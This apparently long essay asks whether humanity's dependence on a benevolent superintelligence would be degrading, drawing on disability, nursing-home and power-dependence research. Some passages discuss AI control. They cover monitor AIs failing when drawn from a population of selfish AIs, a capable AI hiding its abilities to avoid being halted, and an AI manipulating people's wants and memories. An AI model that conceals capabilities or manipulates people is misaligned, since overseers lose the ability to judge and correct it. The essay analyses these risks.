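No third party could supervise a superintelligent carer. Some human carers have also gone unsupervised, and some people in their care suffered terribly, like the men whom staff hosed down in groups around 1960. But many parents on remote farms must have raised their children well with nobody watching. Lack of supervision does not itself degrade anyone, but it lets degradation go on for years.

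*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes people and a superintelligence as living in "statelessness", because no third party could enforce an agreement between them. It nevertheless argues that even a misaligned superintelligence bent on making paperclips would have an incentive to rule like a rational autocrat. This may be some comfort, but autocrats usually spare their subjects because they live off them. A superintelligence that wanted nothing from people would have no such reason to spare them, and they could rely only on its benevolence. A law would not change this unless somebody could enforce it. Mohseni points out that once people have no leverage over the AI, the enforcer has to be either another AI or a constraint inside the first one, so people would still be relying on the motives of a machine.

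The superintelligence's reasons may be beyond human understanding. Sesha cannot understand why she needs an injection, and most patients could not follow the evidence behind their tablets. This does not degrade them, because other people can check the doctor's work. Nobody could check the superintelligence's work for the ward, and she might not even be able to dispute what had happened in her own life. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that when one party keeps a full record of a relationship and the other forgets, the one with the record can control the account of what happened. Suppose the ward says that she never agreed to move house, and the superintelligence plays back a conversation from eleven years ago in which she did. She cannot know whether she changed her mind in a later conversation. Dorri and Zwick are writing about companies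 and their chatbots, and they offer propositions for others to test, but patients who dispute a hospital's notes face a similar problem.

The ward's dependence is shared by the whole species, which has never happened before. The closest cases are a colony or a refugee camp, where everyone a person knows may depend on the same outside authority. Imperial rule degraded colonised peoples by treating them as inferior to other human beings. If everyone were a ward, the loss would instead be that no human outsiders remained. A refugee can hope that another country will take her in, and a journalist can visit the camp and report on conditions there. A ward would have nowhere to flee, and no visitor could tell her that people elsewhere live differently.

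### Shaping what people want

People have shaped what some animals want far more thoroughly than parents shape their children. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) uses this as its model for how a superintelligence might treat weaker beings. Humans bred dogs, sheep and horses for their behaviour as well as their bodies, and control where they live, whether they breed and how they die. Humans are also fond of many of these animals, but a farmer can nurse a lamb and later sell it for meat without feeling that he has betrayed it.

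The "Shepherd Test" would measure whether an AI can manage relationships like this. The AI receives four scores between 0 and 1: how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals, how far it controls them, how much care it gives without benefiting directly, and how much it prioritizes its own survival. In one proposed version, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot earns rewards only for how well the house runs, so it may help the toy or leave it broken. Bouneffouf and colleagues present the test as a concept and report no trial of it.

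It is unclear what passing the test would show. Bouneffouf and colleagues say that an AI that passed would recognise and avoid the danger of "domesticating" humans, for example by manipulating their preferences. But under their formula, an AI passes only if its scores for using others, controlling them and preserving itself are all well above one half, while its care stays within fixed limits. That description fits a farmer, not an AI that would refuse to domesticate humans. The ward's superintelligence would fail the test because it has no use for her and so would score too low on using others.

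Their idea of "moral manipulation" is more helpful. They define it as the ability to influence another agent's goals, beliefs or behaviour while being aware of the ethical implications, and they find it in parenting, teaching and government. The definition also shows why awareness is not enough, since a superintelligence could think scrupulously about whether to raise people who would be content as wards, conclude that doing so was right, and go ahead.

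Parents shape what their children want, but this does not usually degrade the children, who meet other people and can later reject their upbringing. Domestication, by contrast, works over many generations. Breeders could produce a meek flock by letting the meekest sheep reproduce, without making any bold sheep meek. A superintelligence could likewise slightly change what schools praised in each generation until the population had no wish to govern itself. It could do this while leaving every living person's wishes alone, and no individual could point to anything it had done to her.

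Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, argue that justice requires giving domesticated animals citizenship as well as compassionate care. Many readers will think this goes too far for sheep, but it is much easier to accept for the ward, who can say what she wants besides care.

The table sets the seven features against the four cases. The last column gives the answer for human relationships in general.

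| Feature | Woman with severe cognitive disabilities | Man who directs an assistant | Adult under kindly guardianship | Satisfied ward | Does it degrade people in human relationships? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ends | Yes, though carers change | The need may last, but he can replace each assistant | Perhaps, though a court can end it | Yes | Not by itself |
| Roles never reverse | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | Not by itself |
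| Carer needs nothing from her or him | No | No, the assistant needs wages | Rarely | Yes | Not by itself, but it removes bargaining power |
| No third party can supervise | No, if the state does its job | No | No | Yes | Often, because abuse can continue |
| Reasons beyond understanding | Often beyond hers, but not beyond other people's | No | Sometimes beyond hers, but not beyond other people's | Possibly beyond everyone's | Rarely, if others can check |
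| Covers the whole species | No | No | No | Yes | No precedent |
| Carer can shape wants | Somewhat | Little | Somewhat | Yes, perhaps without limit | It can, if the person has no chance to reject the result |

### Power as the other side's dependence

The table does not show how the features affect one another, but a theory that the sociologist Richard Emerson developed for small groups, such as children playing together, helps explain this. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) objected to calling people "powerful" without saying over whom. A man may have power over his family while his employer has power over him, so power must belong to a relationship rather than a person.

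Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tried. He held that this power equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with B's investment in goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become easier for B to reach without A. These goals can include being left alone, so the definition covers dependence on A's restraint as well as on A's help. B can also have power over A, so A's advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A.

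Emerson did not specify exactly how stakes and alternatives combine. The example below divides stakes by alternatives, using invented numbers. In every row, the person being helped has a stake of 10 because he could not live without the help.

| Carer | Person's stake ÷ alternatives | Person's dependence | Carer's stake ÷ alternatives | Carer's dependence | Carer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
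| Assistant who is easy to replace | 10 ÷ 5 | 2 | 6 ÷ 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Only assistant in the district | 10 ÷ 1 | 10 | 6 ÷ 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Superintelligence | 10 ÷ 0.1 | 100 | 0 ÷ 3 | 0 | 100 |

The man and the assistant in the top row are evenly matched. He needs her help to get out of bed and she needs the job, but he could find another assistant and she could find another job. If every other assistant leaves the district, she gains a large advantage without becoming more skilful or wanting more power. The superintelligence's advantage is far larger because the person has almost no alternative to it and it has no stake in him. The 0.1 allows for the few people who might survive in the woods, and without that option the calculation would require dividing by zero.

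His need is the same throughout, so need alone cannot explain the differences in power. If the superintelligence needed something that only people could give it, its dependence on them might also be 10 ÷ 0.1, or 100. It would then have no power advantage, although people would need it as much as ever. Emerson thought that power would still exist in such a balance, since each side could exert profound control over the other.

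People might have some leverage over a benevolent superintelligence because it wants them to flourish, just as a mother wants her baby to stop crying. Perhaps they could make it listen by going on hunger strike. This would work if the superintelligence cared about what people wanted and let them decide that for themselves. But if it cared only about their contentment and could shape their wants, it could make them content without giving in to their demands. People would then lose their only leverage, because they could no longer withhold their contentment.

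### Four ways to even things up

Emerson thought unequal relationships tend to change, and he identified four ways they can become more equal. He illustrated them with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with until A meets a third child. Because A now has an alternative, B starts agreeing to A's proposals more often.

B can withdraw by losing interest in playing. The wards could withdraw only in part. They could refuse the superintelligence's entertainments, and perhaps its medicine, but they would still need food, and they would still need the superintelligence not to harm them. Withdrawal can also be sad. Emerson saw it in people at the bottom of a caste system, who suffered less from what they could not have because they had given up wanting it.

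B can find other friends. Emerson also mentions the Hopi, among whom a child could turn to many "mothers". The ward, as described, has no other carer. People might have kept an alternative if they had preserved their own farms and hospitals, or had more than one superintelligence to turn to.

A dependent person can give the person they depend on a greater stake in the friendship, usually by offering status. Groups do this when they flatter a valued member who might leave. Praise is easy to give and many people crave it, but a superintelligence that needed nothing would not crave it. People in its care could use this option only if its designers had made it value their good opinion, and even then it would have to want their honest opinion rather than one it had trained them to give.

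B can also join forces with others, as workers do in a trade union, so that A has nobody else to turn to. The same process limits authority. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers support the demand, but if he tells her to polish his car, they will take her side. A coalition of all humanity against the superintelligence would make no difference, because a strike puts no pressure on a carer that does not need people's work.

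The wards would therefore keep part of one method and lose the others, unless somebody had protected them in advance. They might still feel better through what Emerson calls "cost reduction", a separate process in which the weaker party changes her values so that giving way hurts less. In his example, a young woman with strict morals badly wants to go out with a man who demands sex. His power falls if she loses interest in dating, but if she relaxes her morals instead, this demand stops hurting and she remains exposed to his next one. If a ward became content in this second way, we could not judge from her contentment whether her position had improved.

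Emerson reported two experiments that supported parts of the theory. People conformed more to a group if they had more invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them. This is evidence about small groups of people, and nobody can test the superintelligence row. But Mohseni reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of bargaining. In this model, an AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if they have enough leverage, which is what the AI would lose without their cooperation plus any further loss they could impose on it.

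Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people need 10 per cent of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without them, a bargain that gives them 10 per cent is possible. If it would lose only 5 per cent and they could inflict damage worth another 2 per cent, no such bargain is possible, because their total leverage of 7 per cent is less than the 10 per cent they need. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that leverage will shrink as AI becomes more capable. Even without leverage, the ward need not be poor, because her superintelligence cares about her, but her comfort depends entirely on that care.

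### A difference of degree

People who think the ward's dependence differs from ours only in degree can point out that nearly every feature in the table has a human precedent. City-dwellers already rely on food and electricity systems that they cannot leave and do not understand, and many of their wants come from advertising, yet few of them feel degraded. There might also be no clear point at which dependence became something new. An AI might give slightly better medical advice than a doctor, then much better advice, and eventually advice that no doctor could check. Anyone who accepts the beginning of this process but rejects the end needs to explain which step made the dependence degrading.

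The most serious argument for this side concerns Sesha. She will always need care, will never look after her carers, and cannot follow their reasons for most of what they do. If these facts make the ward's dependence degrading, they must make Sesha's degrading too. Kittay spent decades arguing against that conclusion, and it would be shameful to revive it in an argument about machines.

### A difference of kind

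The best reply is to accept all these precedents and explain why each feature does so little harm in human life. In each case, somebody outside the relationship can notice that it has gone wrong and do something about it. Sesha cannot understand a surgeon's reasons, but another surgeon can. Her need is permanent, but her carers change. Children absorb their parents' wishes, but at school they meet people who want other things. A pensioner who has nothing to offer his benefactor may still be able to sue the benefactor.

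The seven features together leave nobody to do this. If every human depends on the same carer, nobody is outside the relationship. If nobody understands the carer's reasons, nobody can show that it has made a mistake, and even if someone did, no third party could make it act on the objection. Because it does not need people, they cannot put pressure on it. If it has shaped what they want, they may not want to try.

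A small step can create a difference of kind if it removes the last means of correcting a relationship, and people might not notice when they took it. A family can lock the front door without trapping itself if the back door opens, but locking the back door too traps everyone inside, although the second lock is no stronger than the first. This also answers the argument about Sesha. She has several of the ward's features but not the combination, and the presence of other people protects her, rather than any ability of her own.

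If a carer were certain to be benevolent, its wards would not need the power to correct it as protection from cruelty, but they might still need that power to fix mistakes. Morris's young man seems to have needed someone to look at his situation afresh more than he needed protection from cruelty. A superintelligence would probably make fewer mistakes than his school did, but it is not obvious that it could never make any. Even if it never did, people could still object to having no say. Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, shows that such an objection can be coherent. He explains that people can prefer there to be no God without relying on the argument from evil or denying God's goodness. A ward can likewise admit that her carer is good and still regret that nobody can correct it, which is close to the republican complaint about domination.

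The argument for a difference of kind is stronger. It shows that, although human dependence is often acceptable, we cannot infer that the ward's position is too, because people have depended on one another only where others could step in. It does not prove that her life is degrading.

### What institutions could change

No institution could reverse the roles in any serious way, so that people cared for the superintelligence, or make every person clever enough to follow its reasons. At most, people could require it to choose plans they can understand, even when other plans would work better. This would also help with Wikler's worry that the tasks of ordinary life could outgrow human competence. Institutions can do least about the fixed roles and the gap in understanding, but it is encouraging that Sesha lives with both and neither degrades her.

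Whether dependence can end depends partly on preparation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people should ask whether they could take a task back in practice, not just whether they have the right to. A hospital may have legal authority over its AI system and a switch to turn it off, but be unable to use either because it has no other way to treat its patients. Independent backup systems, rehearsed transitions and staff who keep their expertise would reduce that problem, and are much easier to set up before the old skills have gone.

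Institutions could also prevent dependence from becoming universal. If some regions kept their own schools, hospitals and farms, everyone else would have somewhere to go and something to compare their lives with. The superintelligence would have to leave those regions alone, but at the beginning people could decide not to connect them to it.

Superintelligent AIs are harder to supervise than people. People might use several AIs to watch one another, but Mohseni shows how this can fail if the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they monitor. In the model, AIs that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, so monitors have to take enough from selfish AIs to cancel this advantage. Suppose that good AIs leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, that honest monitors catch half of the selfish AIs, and that a selfish AI loses 40 per cent of its resources when caught.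 With these invented figures, the selfish AIs die out if they make up less than half the population. Above half, too many of the monitors are selfish, and the selfish AIs take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population.

People could keep the superintelligence dependent on them for a while by controlling its chips and electricity. But most people would gain little, because only those who controlled the supply would have leverage. If several groups could supply the same thing, they would undercut one another until none had any leverage. If only one group could, everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill as well as the superintelligence's.

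Rules could limit how far the superintelligence shapes what people want. Dorri and Zwick suggest several, including letting people see, challenge and delete what an AI stores about them, making it erase old records, keeping information about different parts of their lives separate, and having outsiders audit it. A superintelligence that could not look up every moment of weakness in a person's past would be less able to steer her, though it would still influence her, as any constant companion does. Dorri and Zwick also want people to be able to take their records to another provider, but this would work only if another provider existed.

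Most of these measures have to come early. Mohseni argues that people should bind AI to future terms while they can still stop the transition to AI that does not need people, since any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. People may also misjudge how much time they have, because if they are known to halt any AI that proves highly capable, even an AI that cares about them may have a reason to hide its abilities. A rule that the superintelligence could repeal would last only as long as the superintelligence wanted to keep it. If the superintelligence could not repeal the rule, the people it protected would no longer be satisfied wards.

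## What people who live with lasting dependence report

Since the 1970s, researchers have been collecting evidence on whether people feel degraded by needing help or by losing control over it, mostly from disabled adults, nursing-home residents and people close to death. If the need itself is degrading, those who need the most help should feel the most degraded, and it should matter little who directs that help. If the cause is loss of control, two people with the same need should feel quite differently when only one of them has a say.

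### How people rate their lives

Great need does not seem to make most people miserable. *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) reports interviews with 153 disabled people. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said that their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger call this a paradox because most outsiders see such lives as undesirable. The word makes it easy to forget that nearly half did not call their lives good. People who rated their lives well and people who rated them badly gave similar reasons, namely whether they had found a balance of body, mind and spirit, and how they got on with the people around them.

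Outsiders can be very wrong about what it is like to live with lasting dependence. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) cites a 1994 survey in which 86 per cent of people with high-level quadriplegia, who need help with almost everything physical, rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of the emergency staff surveyed thought they would rate theirs that way if they had the same condition. Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, compiled the list with Gill's help and had good reason to pick striking figures. "Average or better" is also a low bar. Even so, the gap is too wide for selective quotation to explain.

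People who say they are happy may just have got used to their circumstances. The Reeve Foundation's *The Disability Paradox Explained* reports two versions of this suspicion. One is that disabled people resemble the "happy slave", who thinks he is happy because he knows no better. The other is that they are cheerful in public and miserable in private. The article also discusses a film whose presenter, who has brittle bone disease and severe depression, doubts that other disabled people are as happy as they say.

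Jason Riis and colleagues tested something close to the second version in 2005. They gave 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them repeatedly for a week to record their mood. It is harder to keep up a pretense of happiness this way than in an interview. The patients turned out to be about as happy as the healthy people, who had expected dialysis to make life much worse.

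But people do not always adapt. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Richard Lucas examined 679 people who had become disabled while taking part in an annual German survey, using about seven years of answers from before the disability and seven from after it. Their satisfaction with life fell substantially and recovered little. This shows that people with lasting impairments do not automatically report that all is well, which makes their good reports more credible. It does not show that dependence caused the fall, because Lucas measured disability as a whole, which can bring pain and a lower income as well as a need for help.

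None of these studies separates how much help people need from how much control they have over it. A quadriplegic man who rates his life highly may have chosen his own assistant, or he may have learned to put up with a care agency's rota.

### What dying patients fear losing

Oregon lets terminally ill adults with less than six months to live obtain a lethal drug. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) covers 400 people who died by taking it in 2025. Doctors report on a form which of seven concerns contributed to the patient's request, and they can name several. They named loss of autonomy for 89 per cent of patients, loss of dignity for 65 per cent and loss of control of bodily functions for 53 per cent. They named being a burden on family, friends or caregivers for 39.8 per cent, and pain or the fear of it for 37 per cent.

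The 89 per cent figure cannot settle this debate, although it is the best known and people who think control is what matters like to quote it. "Losing autonomy" is ambiguous. A woman who says it may mean that she can no longer get to the lavatory by herself, or that other people now decide when she goes, and the form does not distinguish the two.

Comparing the answers gives a little evidence that losing autonomy can be bad without being degrading. Doctors named loss of autonomy for 356 patients and loss of dignity for 260, so they named autonomy but not dignity for at least 96. The figure for bodily functions suggests that needing care can be distressing even for someone who directs it, since a man can tell his assistant exactly when to change the sheets and still wish that nobody had to.

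The patients were also unusual. They accounted for about 1 per cent of deaths in Oregon, 94 per cent of them were white, and half had at least a bachelor's degree. People who care a great deal about control are presumably the most likely to ask for control over their own death. The doctors had known them for a median of four weeks, and the doctors' "don't know" answers are counted as "no".

Most dying people do not seem to feel degraded. In a 2002 study by the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues, only 16 of 213 terminally ill patients said that loss of dignity was a great concern. Those 16 needed more help and were more distressed than the others, but it is unclear whether the need or the distress came first. In a later survey, Chochinov's group gave patients a list of things that could affect their sense of dignity. More than four in five chose being treated without respect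 or understanding, and as many chose feeling a burden to others.

Other people can stop disrespecting a patient without reducing the patient's need for care. Feeling like a burden is closer to a complaint about the need itself, because a daughter who provides care is no less tired when the patient directs it. A superintelligence that never tired would remove this source of shame more completely than any human carer could, at least for people who believed it did not mind caring for them.

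### The nursing home and the plants

Experiments show the effects of control better than surveys do, because researchers can change how much control people have and see what follows. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the most famous one in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, and described it in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make.

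At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator stressed that residents were responsible for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to look after. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, who also got plants, but the staff watered them. Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor had better ratings for alertness, activity and general well-being than those on the second.

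The happiness scores come from the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. The figures for deaths over the next eighteen months come from Green, a psychologist at York University in Toronto who went back to the original papers (Green, 2014).

| | Residents responsible (fourth floor) | Staff responsible (second floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness a week before | 6.31 | 5.99 |
| Happiness three weeks after | 6.65 | 5.84 |
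| Deaths within eighteen months | 7 of 47 | 13 of 44 |

The difference in deaths made the study famous, but its statistical significance was overstated. Rodin and Langer's 1977 follow-up reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. A year later they published a correction, lowering the score to 1.73 and calling the finding "only marginally significant". Green puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance alone at about 8 per cent, and doubts that the journal would have published the finding with that figure.

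Hall's more basic complaint, in *Hotels and houseplants*, an article for The Skeptic, is that Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two treatments instead of individual residents. One floor may have had more sunlight, fitter residents or kinder nurses. This is a serious problem because the usual calculations treat the 91 residents as separate trials, when only two floors were compared. But Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no real effect on deaths, since we might see death rates of 15 and 30 per cent either because control saved lives or because the second floor was unlucky.

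The happiness result is weak too. It is based on 45 people, because about half the residents gave no usable answers. The fourth floor was also happier to begin with, and the second floor became slightly less happy after the administrator told its residents that the staff would take care of everything. Part of the gap may therefore reflect harm from that speech rather than benefit from the one given to the fourth floor. That would be the more interesting finding for the satisfied ward, since a superintelligence that promised to take care of everything would be telling people much the same thing.

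The correction has done little to stop people repeating the finding. Hall counts more than 900 citations of the follow-up and perhaps three of the correction. Years later, Langer still told a conference of care providers that residents who looked after a plant tended to live longer, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in McKnight's.

Later work supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is not much stronger. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a similar experiment in which 14 residents heard a message about personal control and had real chances to exercise it, while another 14 heard how committed the home was to looking after them. The first group came to see themselves as more competent and had higher self-esteem. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* discusses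 homes that let residents make decisions such as when to get up, and reports that adverse health events fell after one reorganisation. That reorganisation also changed the home's layout and atmosphere, so residents' greater control may not fully explain the drop.

### When the students stopped visiting

People who choose when a visitor comes also know when to expect her, so the benefit might come from knowing rather than choosing. The psychologist Richard Schulz tried to separate the two in an experiment published in 1976. He divided forty people in a retirement home into four groups, and students visited three of the groups over two months. The first group chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted. The second could not choose but knew when to expect them. The third had unannounced visits, and the fourth had none.

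*Interventions targeting social isolation in older people*, a systematic review, reports that residents who could choose or predict the visits were happier, more hopeful and more active than the others, and their use of medicine rose less. But there was no significant difference between those who chose the visits and those who merely knew when to expect them. The reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias, and with about ten people in each group it could easily have missed a modest advantage of choosing. Still, the result casts some doubt on the view that control is all that matters.

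The man whose agency sends an assistant at half past nine every morning also knows when to expect her, but he still lost his job, whereas Schulz's residents had no jobs to get to. Predictability may be nearly as good as control for someone who has nothing planned besides the visit, but much worse than control for someone with plans of his own.

The visits stopped when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa went back to the home 24, 30 and 42 months later. The residents who had chosen or predicted their visits had declined sharply, while those who had gained nothing from the experiment had stayed much as they were. We can only guess why. Perhaps the residents who declined missed the students more because they had come to count on them, or had learned to expect a say in their lives and then found that they had none.

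These residents could choose the day and time of a student's visit, but Schulz decided when the visits would end. In Pettit's terms they had latitude but not liberty, and for two months that latitude did them a lot of good. A ward might enjoy the same benefit for life if her superintelligence never withdrew what it had given her, but she would have to count on that, as the residents did.

### Feeling controlled

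Most research on old people in care is observational. Researchers ask residents how much say they have and how they feel, then look for a connection. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* combines eight such studies. Residents who felt more controlled had somewhat lower well-being, with a correlation of −0.16 overall and −0.28 for psychological well-being. (A correlation of 0 means no connection, and −1 a perfect inverse one.) Feeling controlled showed no connection with physical well-being.

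A correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how residents feel, so much else must affect it. Nor does it show which causes which. Being ordered about may make a woman unhappy, but unhappiness may also make her quicker to feel ordered about, and staff may give more orders to residents who are already doing badly.

Residents' idea of autonomy seems closer to Judy Heumann's than to the rehabilitation experts'. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review of 46 studies by Moilanen, Kangasniemi and colleagues (2020), describes autonomy as a matter of the opportunities residents had. *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, the plan for a trial of activities that residents choose, cites research that people can feel autonomous while depending on help. As their bodies weaken, they change what they count as independence,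 and they value making meaningful choices as well as doing things unaided. This is good news for the man with the assistant, but we would also expect it of people who lower their standards when they have to.

Lowering them may sometimes be wise. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found that very old people who felt in control of their lives did not survive longer than the rest. It also found signs that a fatalistic attitude might have helped, at least among people in poor health. The researchers speculate that people near the end of life may benefit from accepting that they can no longer do much about it. The ward, by contrast, is a healthy adult who has not lost her chances to act through age or illness.

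### Hiring the helper, and having a guardian

Comparing people who hire their own assistants with people whose assistants come from an agency does not clearly show whether control over help makes people happier, because those who hire their own are often better organised, richer or less impaired. Asking people to rate their help does not solve this problem. The Independent Living Institute describes a study of 45 people with assistants that combined the help's availability, quality and cost, and the person's control over it, into one index, so someone with a high score might be happy because she was in charge or because the assistant turned up.

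An experiment in Arkansas produced better evidence by assigning people at random. From the end of 1998, about 2,000 people entitled to help at home through Medicaid, the public insurance for poorer Americans, volunteered to take part. Some got a monthly allowance to hire whomever they liked, including relatives, and the rest stayed with the ordinary agency service. Leslie Foster and colleagues reported in 2003 that after nine months the people with allowances were more satisfied with their care and their lives. They also had fewer unmet needs, and their health was no worse.

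This is probably the best evidence that control over help makes dependence easier to live with, because the two groups had similar needs at the start. But agencies in Arkansas were short of workers, so some people in the comparison group got no paid help at all, and part of the gain came from having an assistant at all rather than from employing one. Everyone in the experiment had also volunteered for a chance to direct their own care, so we can't infer much about people who would find that a nuisance. Finally, participants reported being satisfied, which is related to feeling less degraded but not the same.

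The evidence on guardianship is much poorer because courts appoint guardians for people they believe cannot manage, rather than at random. If people with supported decision-making have more friends and better jobs than people with guardians, they may have been more able all along, or had more energetic families. Following the same people from one arrangement to the other would be more informative. Ireland's review of its old wardships offers a chance to do this, though the first people discharged may well be the most capable, and people who have just regained their rights may be cheerful only temporarily.

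### Help from a machine

Would it feel less degrading if a machine did the washing and lifting? In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of robot, for delivering supplies, helping patients into bed, monitoring their vital signs and helping them move around. The caregivers mostly liked the idea, especially for carrying things and heavy physical work, but less so for tasks with a lot of personal contact. Some thought robots would give patients more autonomy. The caregivers also worried about whether the robots would be dependable and wanted people to oversee them.

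The online survey collected carers' opinions, and patients may see things differently. Emergency staff were badly wrong about life with quadriplegia, so a nurse's guess about how it feels to be lifted out of the bath by a robot may also be wrong.

The dialysis patients are a closer case, because they could not live without a machine and their moods were still about as good as other people's. But a dialysis machine has no opinions about its patient and makes no decisions for her, and a nurse is there too. A simple machine might also be less embarrassing than a person, because it can't be disgusted or tell anyone. A superintelligence would be more like a witness, since it would understand what it saw and might remember it forever. Nobody yet knows whether people would mind that as they mind a stranger in the bathroom.

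### What carries over to the ward

Much of what makes dependence humiliating in these studies is ordinary bad treatment, such as disrespect, visitors who come without warning, help that doesn't arrive, and knowing that one is wearing somebody out. A benevolent superintelligence could end nearly all of it. It could also give the people in its care every kind of control that the researchers gave their subjects, which was limited to plants, visiting times, breakfast and the choice of a helper. If the findings hold for them, they should feel well, perhaps better than most people in human care do now.

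We cannot learn much from these studies about the control she lacks. No researcher compared people who could overrule the whole arrangement with people who could not. The residents in Connecticut could water their own plants, but none of them ran the home, and the residents in Schulz's study could not make the students keep visiting. So the evidence that control matters covers only control within an arrangement that somebody else had set up.

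Many of the studies also measured how much control people felt they had, and the ward's carer could make her feel in control without giving her any control. If it asked for her opinion every morning but always had a good reason for doing something else, she might still score very well on a questionnaire about autonomy.

Her contentment would also be poor evidence about her standing, because people can get used to mistreatment. The men whom staff hosed down in a dormitory might have rated their lives as average or better.

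Everyone in these studies also lived among other people who could step in. The nursing homes had inspectors, most residents must have had a relative or friend somewhere, and Arkansas could change its rules. We do not know how much of the well-being they reported depended on the possibility of outside help, because nobody has studied dependent people without it. Even the research relied on outsiders. Green could recount the deaths in Connecticut because he did not live in the home and nobody there could stop him. If everyone were a ward of a superintelligence, any survey of wards would have to be done by another ward or by the superintelligence itself.
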